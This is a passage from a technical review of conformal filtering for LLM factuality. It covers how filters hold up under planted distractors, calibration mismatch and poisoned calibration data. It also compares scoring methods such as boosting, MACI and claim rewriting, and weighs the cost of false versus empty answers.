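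A wrong document can make the generator and the scorer fail together. Suppose a search for a physicist returns the page of a footballer with the same name. The generator may copy the footballer's birthplace, and an entailment model will then correctly find that the document supports this false claim and give it a high score. In the distractor experiments, by contrast, the scorer always had a good text to check against. Losses in a deployed system could therefore be larger than in the experiments, at least for questions where retrieval fails.

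No published study appears to have repeated the distractor tests with real retrieval. Rehman and Yeh cited those tests and used real searches, but they planted no false claims. Their results confirm that strict factuality targets empty many responses, but don't show how many more would be empty with distractors.

Under their scoring method, one misleading passage is enough to raise a claim's score, so a bad search could cause trouble. In Rehman and Yeh's agentic system, an agent that searches for the wrong person will collect passages that match its mistaken query, and claims based on those passages can score well.

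### How closely distractors resemble real errors

*Mycelium* (2026), a study of benchmarks for detecting false statements, divides errors into three kinds. Natural errors are ones models make in ordinary use, semi-natural errors are ones models make under conditions researchers set up to cause them, and synthetic errors are ones researchers create themselves. Distractors are synthetic, and *Mycelium* warns that performance on synthetic errors doesn't necessarily transfer to natural ones.

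How the errors are created can change the result completely. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) used conformal prediction with about 600 calibration examples to set a threshold for catching 95% of false answers. The scores combined text similarity, entailment and word overlap. The detector flagged no correct answers when the false answers were real answers to other questions, but it flagged every correct answer on HaluEval, a benchmark whose false answers were written by ChatGPT.

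This comparison is mainly between crude and careful fakes, not between synthetic and real errors as Sinha describes it, because ChatGPT wrote most of HaluEval's false answers when asked for plausible wrong ones. GPT-5 nano made its distractors in a similar way. The results suggest that careful fakes can severely degrade the performance of simple scorers. Sinha also found heavily overlapping scores on RAGTruth, which collects natural errors from several models, so careful fakes may approximate real mistakes better than crude ones do.

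The HaluEval result also shows that estimates based on AUROC can be too optimistic. The entailment model had an AUROC of 0.81, which would count as good. If scores followed the normal distributions assumed earlier, catching 95% of false answers would mean rejecting about two thirds of the correct ones. The entailment model rejected all of them, because many false answers scored near 0 but others scored close to 1, and catching enough of those took a threshold of about 0.999. The table above could be too optimistic for the same reason.

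The failure was specific to simple scorers, though. GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge 200 answers from HaluEval, wrongly flagged only 7% of the correct ones.

Some evidence also suggests that synthetic errors can stand in for real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026), which presents a benchmark of errors in scientific peer reviews, trained detectors only on synthetic errors and tested them on 1,161 real reviews, in which annotators had found 20 genuine errors. One detector, based on Qwen3-32B, found all 20, but its false positive rate was 22.1%, or roughly 250 false alarms if the rate applies to whole reviews. Twenty errors are also too few to show that the detector would catch nearly all others.

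In conformal filtering, false alarms matter as much as detections because each one deletes a true claim. *HalluPeer* supports using synthetic errors to train a detector, but it gives less reason to trust a cutoff calibrated on them, since the cutoff depends on exactly how high the most convincing errors score.

The experiments also put distractors into every response at the same rate, whereas natural errors tend to cluster. The even spread probably makes the reported loss too high, while perfect retrieval makes it too low, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

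Semi-natural errors would avoid several of these problems. PsiloQA, one of the benchmarks that *Mycelium* covers, contains mistakes that models made on their own when the context they needed was withheld. A version for conformal filtering could withhold a document from the generator and the scorer, or give them a misleading one, in a known share of cases. The errors would then cluster as they naturally do, and the test would no longer assume perfect retrieval.

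### Calibrating on another model's claims

The third robustness test by Chen and colleagues examined only the mismatch between GPT-4's calibration examples and three small models' responses, with no planted claims. The filters often missed their targets on all three datasets for Llama-3.2-3B, and mainly on Natural Questions and MATH for SmolLM2-360M.

The entailment scorers that held the factuality target for Qwen3-4B do not seem robust. A mismatch between calibration and test data can move the cutoff in either direction, and the scorers' loss of power suggests that it moved up. The same scorers did worse with Llama, so the results for Qwen3-4B probably depended on which way the cutoff happened to move.

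The two calibration sets differed in more than the generator. GPT-4 answered without the reference texts that the small models had. Humans labelled the GPT-4 claims, and they were more lenient than GPT-5 nano, which labelled the small models' claims. The stricter labels alone could make factuality in the test set look lower than expected from the calibration set. Relabelling the GPT-4 claims with GPT-5 nano would show how much of the shortfall comes from the labels.

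Chance also affects the results, because each calibration set had only 50 examples. At a 90% target, the true success probability varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, even when the calibration and test data match. A small shortfall in a single comparison could therefore be due to chance, but failures across several models and datasets are harder to explain that way.

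Chen and colleagues recommend collecting calibration data with the same generator and scorer that will be used in deployment, but even that may not be enough. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examined eight small models on four datasets, changing only their temperature (how random the output is) and quantization (storing weights less precisely to save memory). These changes shifted the scores enough that tests with matched settings substantially overstated reliability in deployment.

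## Ways to keep more true claims

At a given target, a filter keeps more true claims if its scores separate true claims from false ones more clearly. A developer who can't improve the scores can instead offer readers a weaker guarantee. Researchers report large gains from both approaches, but they measured nearly all of these gains on clean data.

### Giving the scorer better evidence

Chen and colleagues compared scorers on clean data before running their distractor tests. When Qwen3-4B scored answers to MATH problems, giving it the reference text raised power at every target and left fewer responses empty at high targets. On FActScore at a 90% target, numeric scores worked better than yes-or-no answers, and averaging five scores per claim helped consistently. Prompting the scorer to reason step by step or highlight evidence didn't reliably help.

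Larger scorers weren't reliably better either. Power rose with size among the Llama models, showed no trend among the SmolLM2 models and fell among the Qwen3 models. A small entailment model matched or beat the language models' confidence scores on FActScore. Chen and colleagues report that it uses more than 100 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b. Their estimates for a single pass imply a factor of about 29, so the larger figure may include the five samples per claim. They report most of these comparisons only as plots, which show the ranking of scorers more clearly than the size of the gains.

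*Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain. It introduced the relevance score that Rehman and Yeh later used. On FActScore at an 85% target, filtering with this score removed 8.9% of claims, compared with 86.8% when filtering with a language model's own confidence. Better scores may not explain the whole difference. Feng and colleagues note that answers based on retrieved documents contain fewer false claims to begin with, and a filter has little to remove if almost 85% of responses are already clean. With the same score and a 95% target, Rehman and Yeh kept only 4.41% to 31.09% of claims in their six multi-hop settings.

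Filtering by relevance score can also delete true claims that a reader might want. One question in Feng and colleagues' medical data is how soon someone can take Tylenol after a cocktail. The response included the true claim that there is no exact waiting time, but the filter deleted it because its score of 0.231 was below the 0.257 cutoff for a 75% target. Feng and colleagues count this as a benefit because they consider the claim irrelevant, but it seems directly relevant to "how soon".

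### Training the scorer to keep claims

In 2024, Cherian and colleagues introduced conditional boosting, which learns how to combine several existing scores. They trained the combination to maximise the number of claims that survive calibration, rather than to predict which claims are true. Each training step calibrates a cutoff on one part of the data, counts the surviving claims in another part and adjusts the scores' weights to keep more. Because the count changes in jumps, they replaced it with a smooth approximation. They also worked out how a small change in the weights moves the cutoff.

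Cherian and colleagues tested a combination of four scores on MedLFQA, a collection of medical questions, with answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and a 90% target. Mean retention was 39%, against 24% with the best-known of the four scores alone, which counts how often a claim recurs in resampled answers. The method needs a lot of labelled data because the responses used for training can't also be used for calibration. The study used 1,421 responses to train the scorer and choose probability levels, and another 2,354 to calibrate.

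In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) apply the same idea to multi-step reasoning. Their filter keeps a step only if that step and every earlier step it depends on pass the cutoff. The learned scorer combines up to 30 features, including how often a step recurs in resampled solutions, its position and its links to other steps. They compared this scorer with a hand-designed score based on recurrence.

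On 202 MATH problems with an average of 7.3 claims each, the learned scorer kept 1.76 claims per problem at a 97% target, 141% more than the hand-designed score's 0.73. The filter still deleted three quarters of the claims, and response-level factuality was up to half a percentage point below the target. At targets from 92% to 95%, the learned scorer met the target and kept 60% to 105% more claims. At 98% and 99%, it rejected every claim. On FELM, a set of 710 simpler problems, the learned scorer met nine of ten targets between 90% and 99%, but kept more claims than the hand-designed score at only six of those nine.

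One MATH solution with 12 correct steps shows where the gain comes from. It used Vieta's formulas, a valid technique that the model rarely chose again when resampled. Key steps therefore had a recurrence of zero, and the filter deleted all 12 steps when it used the hand-designed score. With the learned scorer, it kept nine because other features made up for the missing recurrence.

Hittesdorf and colleagues also trained a standard classifier on the same features to predict whether claims were correct. At strict targets, filtering by its scores kept almost no claims. A classifier can be right about most claims and still give a few false ones very high scores, and those high scores determine the cutoff.

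### Multiplying scores from several models

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* turns the ideal filter described earlier into a practical one, MACI. MACI estimates each claim's probability of being true, multiplies these probabilities from highest to lowest, and keeps claims until the running product falls below a calibrated cutoff. If three claims score 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95, the running products are 0.99, 0.97 and 0.92, so a cutoff of 0.95 keeps the first two. Whether a claim is kept therefore depends on the scores of the claims ranked above it as well as its own.

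The probabilities come from three large language models. MACI weights the models to let through as few false claims as possible while still recognising most true ones. One model can often detect a false claim that another misses. MACI also calibrates a separate cutoff for each group of responses, such as those to one type of medical question.

The next table compares MACI with the two earlier methods, as run by MACI's researchers. Each cell gives claim retention, then response-level factuality, in percent. WikiBio contains biographies.

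| Dataset and target | MACI | Cherian and colleagues, fixed level | Mohri and Hashimoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA, 80% | 71 / 80 | 56 / 81 | 6 / 80 |
| MedLFQA, 90% | 50 / 90 | 31 / 90 | 2 / 90 |
| MedLFQA, 95% | 30 / 95 | 18 / 95 | 1 / 95 |
| WikiBio, 80% | 43 / 81 | 19 / 79 | 2 / 81 |
| WikiBio, 90% | 25 / 90 | 11 / 89 | 1 / 90 |
| WikiBio, 95% | 13 / 95 | 6 / 93 | 1 / 95 |
| ExpertQA, 80% | 45 / 80 | 18 / 85 | 13 / 91 |
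| ExpertQA, 90% | 15 / 90 | 17 / 85 | 13 / 91 |
| ExpertQA, 95% | 10 / 95 | 17 / 85 | 13 / 91 |

MACI keeps roughly twice as many claims as Cherian and colleagues' method on WikiBio, and 1.3 to 1.7 times as many on MedLFQA. Its advantage disappears at strict targets on ExpertQA, although it is the only method that meets the 95% target there. Even MACI deletes at least 70% of claims at that target on every dataset.

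The comparison with Mohri and Hashimoto's method probably exaggerates MACI's gain. On MedLFQA at a 90% target, that method kept only 2% of claims here, but its recurrence score kept 24% in Cherian and colleagues' experiments. Cherian and colleagues adjusted the cutoff to each prompt, which may explain part of the difference. MACI kept 50%, a smaller gain over the 31% to 39% that the two papers report for Cherian and colleagues' method.

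### Spreading the losses more evenly

Some methods change which responses lose claims without reducing the total loss. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to predict from the prompt how strict the cutoff needs to be. They divide the claims' scores by this prediction and calibrate a single cutoff on the rescaled scores.

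In a test on long answers in eight categories with an 80% target, Mistral 7B's response-level factuality with an ordinary cutoff was 86% for inventions but only 73% for landmarks. Rescaling brought these to 81% and 79%. The average distance from the target across all eight categories fell from 3.60 to 0.87 percentage points. But the filter still removed 82.0% of correct claims, compared with 82.2% before.

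Rubashevskii and colleagues also ran conditional boosting on these answers, and it removed more claims than the ordinary cutoff. Averaged over the eight categories, their figures show that boosting removed 86% of claims for Mistral 7B, compared with 84% for the ordinary cutoff, and 89% compared with 83% for Gemma 3 12B. The gain on medical questions didn't carry over. The researchers suggest that enforcing the target in every category makes the cutoffs too cautious when data are limited.

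Separate cutoffs for each group have the same problem. Splitting 30 calibration responses evenly among five groups leaves six per group, but a 95% target requires at least 19 in each to avoid an infinite cutoff.

### Lowering the stated probability

Cherian and colleagues' other method, level-adaptive conformal prediction, weakens the guarantee for prompts where a strict one would delete too many claims. In their medical experiments, they aimed to keep at least 70% of each response's claims. A model trained on separate data predicts the highest probability of factuality that is compatible with keeping that many, and calibration then makes the stated probabilities accurate on average. For example, among responses with a stated probability between 60% and 65%, about 60% to 65% should contain no false claims.

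The paper's example is GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer to "How often is a shingles vaccine required?" The answer said that the vaccine is typically for adults aged 50 and older, takes two doses two to six months apart, and is currently needed once in a lifetime. It also advised consulting a healthcare provider. Filtering at a fixed 90% target removed nearly all of this. The adaptive method kept almost all of it, with a stated probability of 63%. That method also used the boosted scores, so the lower probability is not the only reason it kept more.

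A stated probability of 63% means that about 37% of such responses contain at least one false claim. A filter with a 90% target can have the same error rate among its non-empty responses, because the target counts empty responses as factual. If the filter is calibrated exactly to 90% and answers only 27% of prompts, 37% of its answers contain a false claim (0.10/0.27), though its readers see only the 90% figure.

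The MACI paper argues that high-stakes uses, such as medicine and law, need a fixed guarantee rather than an adaptive one. It compares the two methods on WikiBio, with the adaptive method set to aim for MACI's average retention. The adaptive method kept 26% of claims with 72% response-level factuality, while MACI kept 28% with 90%. This is good evidence for MACI's scores but not against adaptive levels, because the adaptive method is meant to disclose its lower probabilities. A developer could also combine adaptive levels with MACI's scores.

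The objection is stronger when readers act on an answer without looking at the probability, or when a rule sets the same error limit for every response. The long version of the shingles answer would break a 10% limit even if the system labelled it accurately.

Cherian and colleagues also relaxed the guarantee by allowing up to three false claims per response. They did this for biographies, where their scores tracked the truth too poorly for a useful guarantee of no false claims, and aimed to keep 80% of claims. They suggest this approach for tasks where errors do little harm, such as holiday recommendations.

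### Making a claim vaguer instead of deleting it

A claim can be false in one detail and still contain something true. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) gives the example of a model that wrongly names Los Angeles as the largest US city. Deleting the claim leaves nothing, but the less specific claim that the largest US city is on the coast is true, because New York is coastal too.

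This method samples 100 answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning. It starts with the most common answer and adds the most similar alternatives, forming larger and larger sets. A language model then writes a statement that fits each set. Calibration sets how many of the sampled answers the statement has to cover. Asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model first answered Kiev, which was wrong. A broader statement, placing the birthplace in central or eastern Ukraine, was also wrong. Only "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was broad enough to be correct.

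With this method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could answer every question in SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and be more factual than GPT-4o by giving less specific answers. Jiang and colleagues also found that informativeness fell steadily as factuality rose.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) extends rewriting to long responses. For each doubtful claim, the model writes a series of less specific versions, ending with one that contains no information. It then keeps the most specific version in which its confidence exceeds a threshold. Across five models and two benchmarks, this improved the overall trade-off between errors and retained information by up to 35.61% compared with deleting claims. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) applies similar control to the claims of AI agents.

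Goren and colleagues' threshold limits the share of claims that are false. This is a weaker guarantee than having no false claims, so results for the two are not directly comparable.

Rewriting also makes the non-empty rate much less informative. A system can answer every question and still give almost no information, for example by listing every birthplace as "somewhere in Europe". Deletion is the most extreme kind of rewriting, since an empty response is the least specific one possible.

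Goren and colleagues therefore measure how much information survives, based on how far a claim narrows down the possibilities. Suppose that birthdays are spread evenly over a century. An exact date then picks out one day in about 36,500, which is 15.2 bits of information, while a year picks out one in 100, or 6.6 bits. Replacing the date with the year keeps 44% of the information, where deletion would keep none. (These numbers are an illustration, not from their paper.)

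*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proposes calibrating the model's choice of response instead of editing the response afterwards. The method makes the model more likely to generate responses that are more reliable and useful. Unlike a filter, it could produce a true claim that the original response lacked.

### Whether the gains would survive contamination

None of these methods removes the need for calibration data that resemble deployment. Only Chen and colleagues tested their scorers with planted false claims.

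| Method | What the guarantee assumes | Closest test to contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Scorers compared by Chen and colleagues | Exchangeability | Distractors in test and calibration data |
| Relevance score of Feng and colleagues | Independent draws from one distribution | None reported |
| Boosting and adaptive levels of Cherian and colleagues | Independent draws, with an extension to shifts specified in advance | None reported |
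| MACI | Exchangeability | Easy calibration questions, hard test questions |
| Learned reasoning scores of Hittesdorf and colleagues | Exchangeability | None reported |
| Rescaled scores of Rubashevskii and colleagues | Exchangeability, given the data used to train the network | None reported |
| Rewriting by Jiang and colleagues | Independent draws from one distribution | None reported |
| Rewriting by Goren and colleagues | Calibration data that represent deployment | None reported |

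In MACI's test, the calibration set contained MedLFQA questions that the generator had answered well, and the test set contained ones it had answered badly. At a 90% target, response-level factuality fell to between 82% and 88%, depending on the group. Resampling the calibration set to favour responses that resembled the test data raised factuality to between 89% and 94%, but retention fell from 57% to 35% in one of the three groups and from 55% to 27% in another. The correction relied on visible differences, such as response length and consistency across samples, which a few well-made distractors might not change.

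Learned scores could be especially vulnerable to distractors. Hittesdorf and colleagues examined one correct step and found that about 79% of its score came from its position and its links to other steps. A distractor put in the same place would have the same position, and the same links unless the system redrew them. They also warn that their scorer may not generalise to reasoning that is well structured but wrong. MACI's ensemble might be less vulnerable, since a distractor that gets a high score from one model may not get one from the other two, but this is untested.

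In the earlier model with independent claims, a better scorer helps little if it misses the most convincing false claims. One case had ten claims per response, 10% of them false, and a 90% target, with half of the false claims scoring exactly like true ones in both calibration and deployment. In that case, increasing the separation from 0.5 to 1.5 raises power only from 15% to 20%, compared with a rise from 23% to 60% on clean data.

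If 5% of all claims are false ones that survive the filter as often as true claims do, the filter can keep at most 21% of the true claims, even if its scorer catches all the remaining false ones. This is because the target allows each claim about a 1.05% chance of being both false and kept, and 1.05/5 is 21%. At a 95% target, the limit is about 10%.

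## Choosing a calibration level when the contamination rate is unknown

Before deploying a filter, an operator has to pick a factuality target and a calibration set with some share of false claims. The share in deployment may differ, and as Chen and colleagues note, nobody knows the true rate in practice. The earlier model, which assumes independent claims, gives a rough idea of how much harm a wrong guess does.

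### The cost of a wrong guess

The table assumes ten claims per response, a separation of 0.5, a 90% target and a large calibration set. The first column is the share of false claims in the calibration set, and the headings give the share in deployment. Any extra false claims score like ordinary ones. Each cell gives response-level factuality, then the non-empty rate, in percent. (The calculations in this section are original to this reference unless a source is named.)

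| Assumed share of false claims | Actual share 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 / 99 | 81 / 99 | 65 / 99 | 52 / 98 | 38 |
| 10% | 95 / 92 | 90 / 91 | 81 / 89 | 73 / 88 | 23 |
| 20% | 97 / 74 | 95 / 73 | 90 / 71 | 85 / 68 | 13 |
| 30% | 98 / 62 | 97 / 60 | 93 / 58 | 90 / 55 | 9.5 |

If the operator assumes a contamination rate of 5% and the true rate is 30%, factuality drops to 52%. If the operator assumes 30% and the true rate is 5%, factuality is 98%, but the non-empty rate is 62% instead of the 99% that correct calibration would give. Power has only one column because it depends on the cutoff and the scores of true claims, and neither changes when false claims become more common.

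The non-empty rate hardly changes along a row. An operator who assumed 5% contamination would still see 98% of responses come back non-empty while half of all responses contained a false claim. The operator therefore couldn't tell from the rate of empty responses that the guess was too low.

Factuality depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two shares:

factuality ≈ (1 − α)^(actual share / assumed share).

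With a 90% target, actual factuality is about 0.9², or 81%, if false claims are twice as common as assumed, and about 95% if they are half as common. This approximation doesn't depend on the separation, so a better scorer doesn't reduce the error from a wrong guess. It does reduce the losses from assuming too high a rate. With a separation of 1.5, assuming 30% when the true rate is 5% would still leave 99% of responses non-empty, though power would fall from 76% to 38%.

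### Two routes to the same cutoff

An operator who wants a stricter filter can raise the target or add false claims to the calibration set. Both change only the cutoff, so they are interchangeable when the scorer and deployment distribution are fixed.

Each amount of seeding therefore has an equivalent target. If 5% of claims are false without seeding and the target is 90%, seeding the calibration set until 10%, 20% or 30% of its claims are false has the same effect as leaving it unseeded and raising the target to 94.9%, 97.4% or 98.3%.

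Seeding ties the cutoff to a stated threat, such as "a quarter of the true claims replaced by distractors of this kind", which other people can examine and dispute. A higher target, such as 98.3%, doesn't specify what it is meant to withstand. Seeding also allows the cutoff to adjust when the scorer changes. In the earlier estimates, seeding with 25% distractors was equivalent to a 99.6% target if the distractors scored like true claims, and to 96.8% if they scored like ordinary false ones. If a new scorer gets better at spotting distractors, recalibrating on the seeded data loosens the cutoff, while an operator who had hard-coded 99.6% would keep deleting true claims for no benefit.

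With small calibration sets, the routes can give different cutoffs. Thirty clean responses are too few for a 98.3% target, so the cutoff would be infinite. Thirty seeded responses with a 90% target give the third-highest V as the cutoff, which is finite unless at least three V values are infinite. The seeded claims supply the missing information about rare, convincing errors, so this cutoff is reliable only to the extent that they resemble real errors.

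The equivalence also assumes one cutoff for all responses. Methods with separate cutoffs for each group, such as MACI, can limit seeding to the groups under threat, and no single higher target would have the same effect.

### Calibrating for the worst plausible rate

The most cautious policy is to calibrate for the highest plausible share of false claims. Factuality falls steadily as that share rises, so a filter that meets its target at 30% also meets it at every lower share. This policy requires a defensible upper limit but no deployment data. When contamination is counted in responses, the worst-case level α′ derived earlier serves the same purpose without any assumption about scores.

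If the share is really 5%, this policy empties 37 extra responses in every 100 and deletes three quarters of the true claims that a correctly calibrated filter would keep. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar policy on images from 26 groups, setting the threshold for the hardest group. That policy met a 95% target in all 100 simulated deployments, but coverage was far higher than needed.

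The policy fails when contamination is worse than the operator assumed, and misjudging the kind of false claim can matter more than misjudging the rate. If the operator calibrates for a 30% contamination rate and the true rate is 40%, factuality is 87%. If the true rate is 30% but most of the contaminating claims (25 of the 30 percentage points) score as well as true ones, factuality is 77%.

Someone may also have tampered with the calibration data. The operator can defend against a stated number of altered responses. If at most b calibration responses have a wrong V, moving the cutoff b places up the sorted list, from the kth value to the (k + b)th, makes it at least as high as the cutoff from the untouched data. This works because at least k + b values lie at or below the new cutoff and at most b of them are wrong, so at least k are correct.

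With 1,000 responses and a 90% target, protecting against five altered responses means using the 95th-highest V as the cutoff instead of the 100th-highest, which makes very little difference. With 30 responses, the ordinary cutoff is the third-highest V. Protecting against two altered responses raises it to the highest V, and protecting against three makes it infinite.

Published defences of this kind come from image classification. In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) consider every calibration set that could have existed before an attacker changed up to k labels, and use the most cautious threshold that any of those sets would give. In their test on CIFAR-10, one changed label cut the standard method's coverage from 89.7% to 87.2%, and two cut it to 85.9%. The robust threshold restored it to about 90%. On clean data, protection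 against one changed label increased the average prediction set from 1.41 classes to 1.58.

An attacker might also want the filter to return nothing, which takes only a few very convincing false claims in a small calibration set. In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) defend against both kinds of attack by splitting the calibration data into parts, calibrating on each part separately and combining the resulting prediction sets by vote. Inserting, deleting or relabelling one data point can affect only one part. With 1,000 calibration images in 22 parts, they proved that over 93% of the prediction sets would lose no class if four points were poisoned, and that over 87% would gain no class if 15 were.

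For a filter, each part of the calibration data would produce one cutoff, and voting would mean picking one from the sorted list, so a few corrupted parts could not move the result far. But every part has to be large enough to calibrate on. By Scholten and Günnemann's formula, 22 parts need at least 198 responses in total for a 90% target and 418 for a 95% target.

These defences protect the calibration set but do not address false claims that first appear in deployment. Zargarbashi and colleagues also give a guarantee for altered test inputs, but it requires the alteration to be small under a chosen distance measure, which is hard to apply when someone has replaced a claim entirely.

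### Labelling a sample of deployed responses

An operator who can label some deployed responses doesn't have to rely on a guess. To estimate a share ρ to within ±w with 95% confidence, the usual formula for the number of independently sampled claims is

n = 1.96² × ρ(1 − ρ) / w².

For a share of about 20% and a margin of three percentage points, this gives 683 claims. Sampling 69 responses with ten claims each would be enough only if errors were independent. If the correlation between errors in the same response is 0.3, the required number of claims grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, and the operator needs about 253 responses. If the operator instead labels one randomly chosen claim from each of 683 responses, 683 labels are still enough.

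Suppose a sample puts the contamination rate at 20%, with a margin from 17% to 23%. Calibrating for 23% is sensible because the true rate could be that high. If the true rate is 20%, this choice gives 91% factuality and a non-empty rate of 66%. The non-empty rate would have been 58% with calibration for a worst case of 30%, and 71% with perfect knowledge of the true rate. The sample therefore recovers 8 of the 13 percentage points that calibrating for the worst case would have lost.

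Labelling errors can distort the estimate, especially when few claims are false. If 5% of claims are false and a labeller gets 10% of claims wrong at random, about 14% will appear false, because the true claims mislabelled as false outnumber the claims that are actually false.

A more direct approach is to label whole responses from deployment and use them as the new calibration set. The operator then doesn't have to estimate a contamination rate or assume anything about how the false claims score. Labelers can start with the highest-scoring claim in each response and stop at the first false one, which keeps the number of labels manageable. With 385 responses, the cutoff for a 90% target is the 38th-highest V, and the true success probability at that cutoff varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Clarkson and colleagues point out that the guarantee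 still covers only the mixture as a whole.

Both versions assume that deployment stays as it was when the operator took the sample. If the share of false claims rises to 30% after the operator has calibrated for 23%, factuality drops to 87%. The sample can also miss rare attacks. If 1% of responses are contaminated, a sample of 69 has about an even chance of containing none, and the operator needs 299 responses for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

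### Reweighting calibration data as deployment changes

Labelling is slow and expensive, so some methods are designed to adapt to changes in deployment traffic without new labels. They reuse the old calibration labels but give more weight to the responses that most resemble current traffic.

Suppose the calibration set is half easy topics, on which 2% of filtered responses fail, and half hard topics, on which 18% fail. The overall failure rate is 10%. If 90% of deployed questions are about the hard topics, the rate rises to 16.4%. Reweighting counts the hard calibration responses more heavily to match the deployed mix of topics, which raises the cutoff.

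*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to conformal filtering. It estimates how much more common each kind of response is in deployment than in calibration, and updates the estimate after every new response. To cope with changes of unknown speed, it runs several copies of the estimator that restart after one, two, four, eight and so on steps, and weights them by past performance.

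Hu and colleagues simulated four patterns of changing traffic with a 90% factuality target. On MedLFQA, an ordinary filter kept 91% of claims but reached only 81–83% factuality, while CoFact reached 89–90% and kept about 72% of claims. On a set of biographies, the ordinary filter already reached about 88% factuality. CoFact raised this by one or two percentage points and lowered retention by about three. They also built a test from real users' prompts, calibrating on earlier conversations and testing on later ones. CoFact missed the target during the first 50 steps and came close to it after about 150.

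One comparison raises doubts about the source of CoFact's gain. Hu and colleagues also tested a fixed weighting estimated from all the test responses at once, which a live system couldn't do. When the shift on MedLFQA was constant, the fixed weighting reached 86% factuality and CoFact reached 90%. CoFact's advantage can't have come from tracking changes in the shift, because there were none. It may come partly from CoFact being stricter in general, since it kept 71% of claims while the fixed weighting kept 86%.

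The guarantee rests on two main assumptions. The first is that a given claim, in a given response to a given prompt, is as likely to be true in deployment as in calibration. Distractors needn't violate this, because how often a false claim appears doesn't change whether it is false. The second is that every kind of response found in deployment also appears in the calibration data at some minimum rate. A new kind of false claim violates this, and reweighting the calibration responses can't make up for it. Even for familiar kinds of false claim, CoFact can correct only for differences that its features capture, a limit it shares with MACI's resampling.

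Wang and colleagues study deployments that mix known groups in unknown proportions. One of their methods trains a classifier to recognise which group an input comes from and weights the calibration data accordingly. Another needs no group labels. It weights calibration examples by their similarity to the new input and discards the least similar. They tested this similarity method on Llama 3 8B's answers to TriviaQA and to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The threshold was meant to catch a chosen share of false answers, and the share it caught varied less between deployments than with an ordinary threshold. But the test was an easy one for a similarity measure, because trivia questions and mathematics problems look very different.

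An operator can also refuse unfamiliar inputs. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a paper on translating instructions into formal logic, measures how far new instructions lie from their nearest neighbours in a reference set and defers those that lie unusually far away. The operator chooses how many ordinary instructions the method may defer by mistake. But the paper notes that no procedure with finite data can detect every shifted input. In a claim filter, this check can also miss contamination because an ordinary question can retrieve a misleading document.

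Only feedback about actual errors can reveal false claims that look like other claims. Adaptive conformal inference, a 2021 method by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, lowers the allowed error rate after each failure and raises it slightly after each success. With a 90% target and the commonly recommended step size of 0.005, about 22 failures in a row take the allowed error rate from 10% to zero, and a step ten times smaller takes about 220. The method covers new kinds of false claims, but only after readers have seen some of them, and only if someone labels each response promptly.

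Hu and colleagues ran this method on MedLFQA and reported 97–98% factuality but only 19–27% retention at the recommended step size. These results are hard to reconcile with the update rule, which would have raised the allowed error to about 85% after 2,000 responses with so few failures. At that level a filter should keep nearly everything, so their comparison is weak evidence against the method.

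| Method | What it observes in deployment | Does it cover new kinds of false claims? |
|---|---|---|
| CoFact | Prompts, responses and claims, without labels | No |
| Group classifier | Inputs, without labels | No |
| Similarity weighting | Inputs, without labels | No |
| Screening of unusual inputs | Inputs, without labels | Only if the input itself looks unusual |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Whether each filtered response contained a false claim | Yes, after the first failures |

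CoFact's guarantee is also an average over the whole period of use. A 10% failure rate over 1,000 responses could mean 100 failures in a row, and Hu and colleagues list the lack of guarantees for shorter periods as a limitation.

### Weighing false answers against empty ones

The policies so far treat the target as given. But a 90% target has no special status, and Rehman and Yeh conclude that the choice should depend on how much abstention and lost information an application can tolerate. One way to make that choice explicit is to set a price F for a response with a false claim and a price E for an empty one:

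expected cost per response = F × share with a false claim + E × share that are empty.

A clean, non-empty response costs nothing. Returning nothing to anyone costs E per response, so a filter is worth running only if it costs less than that. This requires

factuality among non-empty responses > 1 − E/F.

If a false answer is ten times as bad as an empty one, more than 90% of the answers readers see must be clean.

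A false answer might be twice as bad as an empty one in a quiz app, and ten times as bad in a medical information service. The next table applies these illustrative weights to GPT-4o-mini's results in Rehman and Yeh's multi-hop study and shows the total penalty per 100 questions, with an empty response counting as 1. The shares of responses with a false claim come from the rank of each cutoff among the 30 calibration responses, because multiplying the published averages would understate them.

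| Target | TriviaQA, quiz app | TriviaQA, medical service | Natural Questions, quiz app | Natural Questions, medical service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 46 | 201 | 74 | 229 |
| 85% | 41 | 144 | 79 | 183 |
| 90% | 41 | 119 | 87 | 165 |
| 92.5% | 43 | 95 | 92 | 144 |
| 95% | 58 | 84 | 97 | 123 |
| No answers at all | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On TriviaQA, the quiz app does best at a target of 85% or 90%, and the medical service at 95%. On Natural Questions, the quiz app should use 80%, the loosest target tested. The medical service should not use the system on these questions, because at every target it does worse than giving no answers. Tightening the target doesn't help, because the share of clean answers stays well below 90%. The differences between neighbouring targets are often small and are based on 60 questions, so only the larger differences mean much.

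The same rule works for an unknown contamination rate if the operator is willing to assign probabilities to it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that 5% of claims in deployment are false, and a 20% chance that 30% are. The model's table of assumed and actual shares, with its 90% target, then gives the following costs per 100 responses.

| Assumed share of false claims | Quiz app | Medical service |
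|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 177 |
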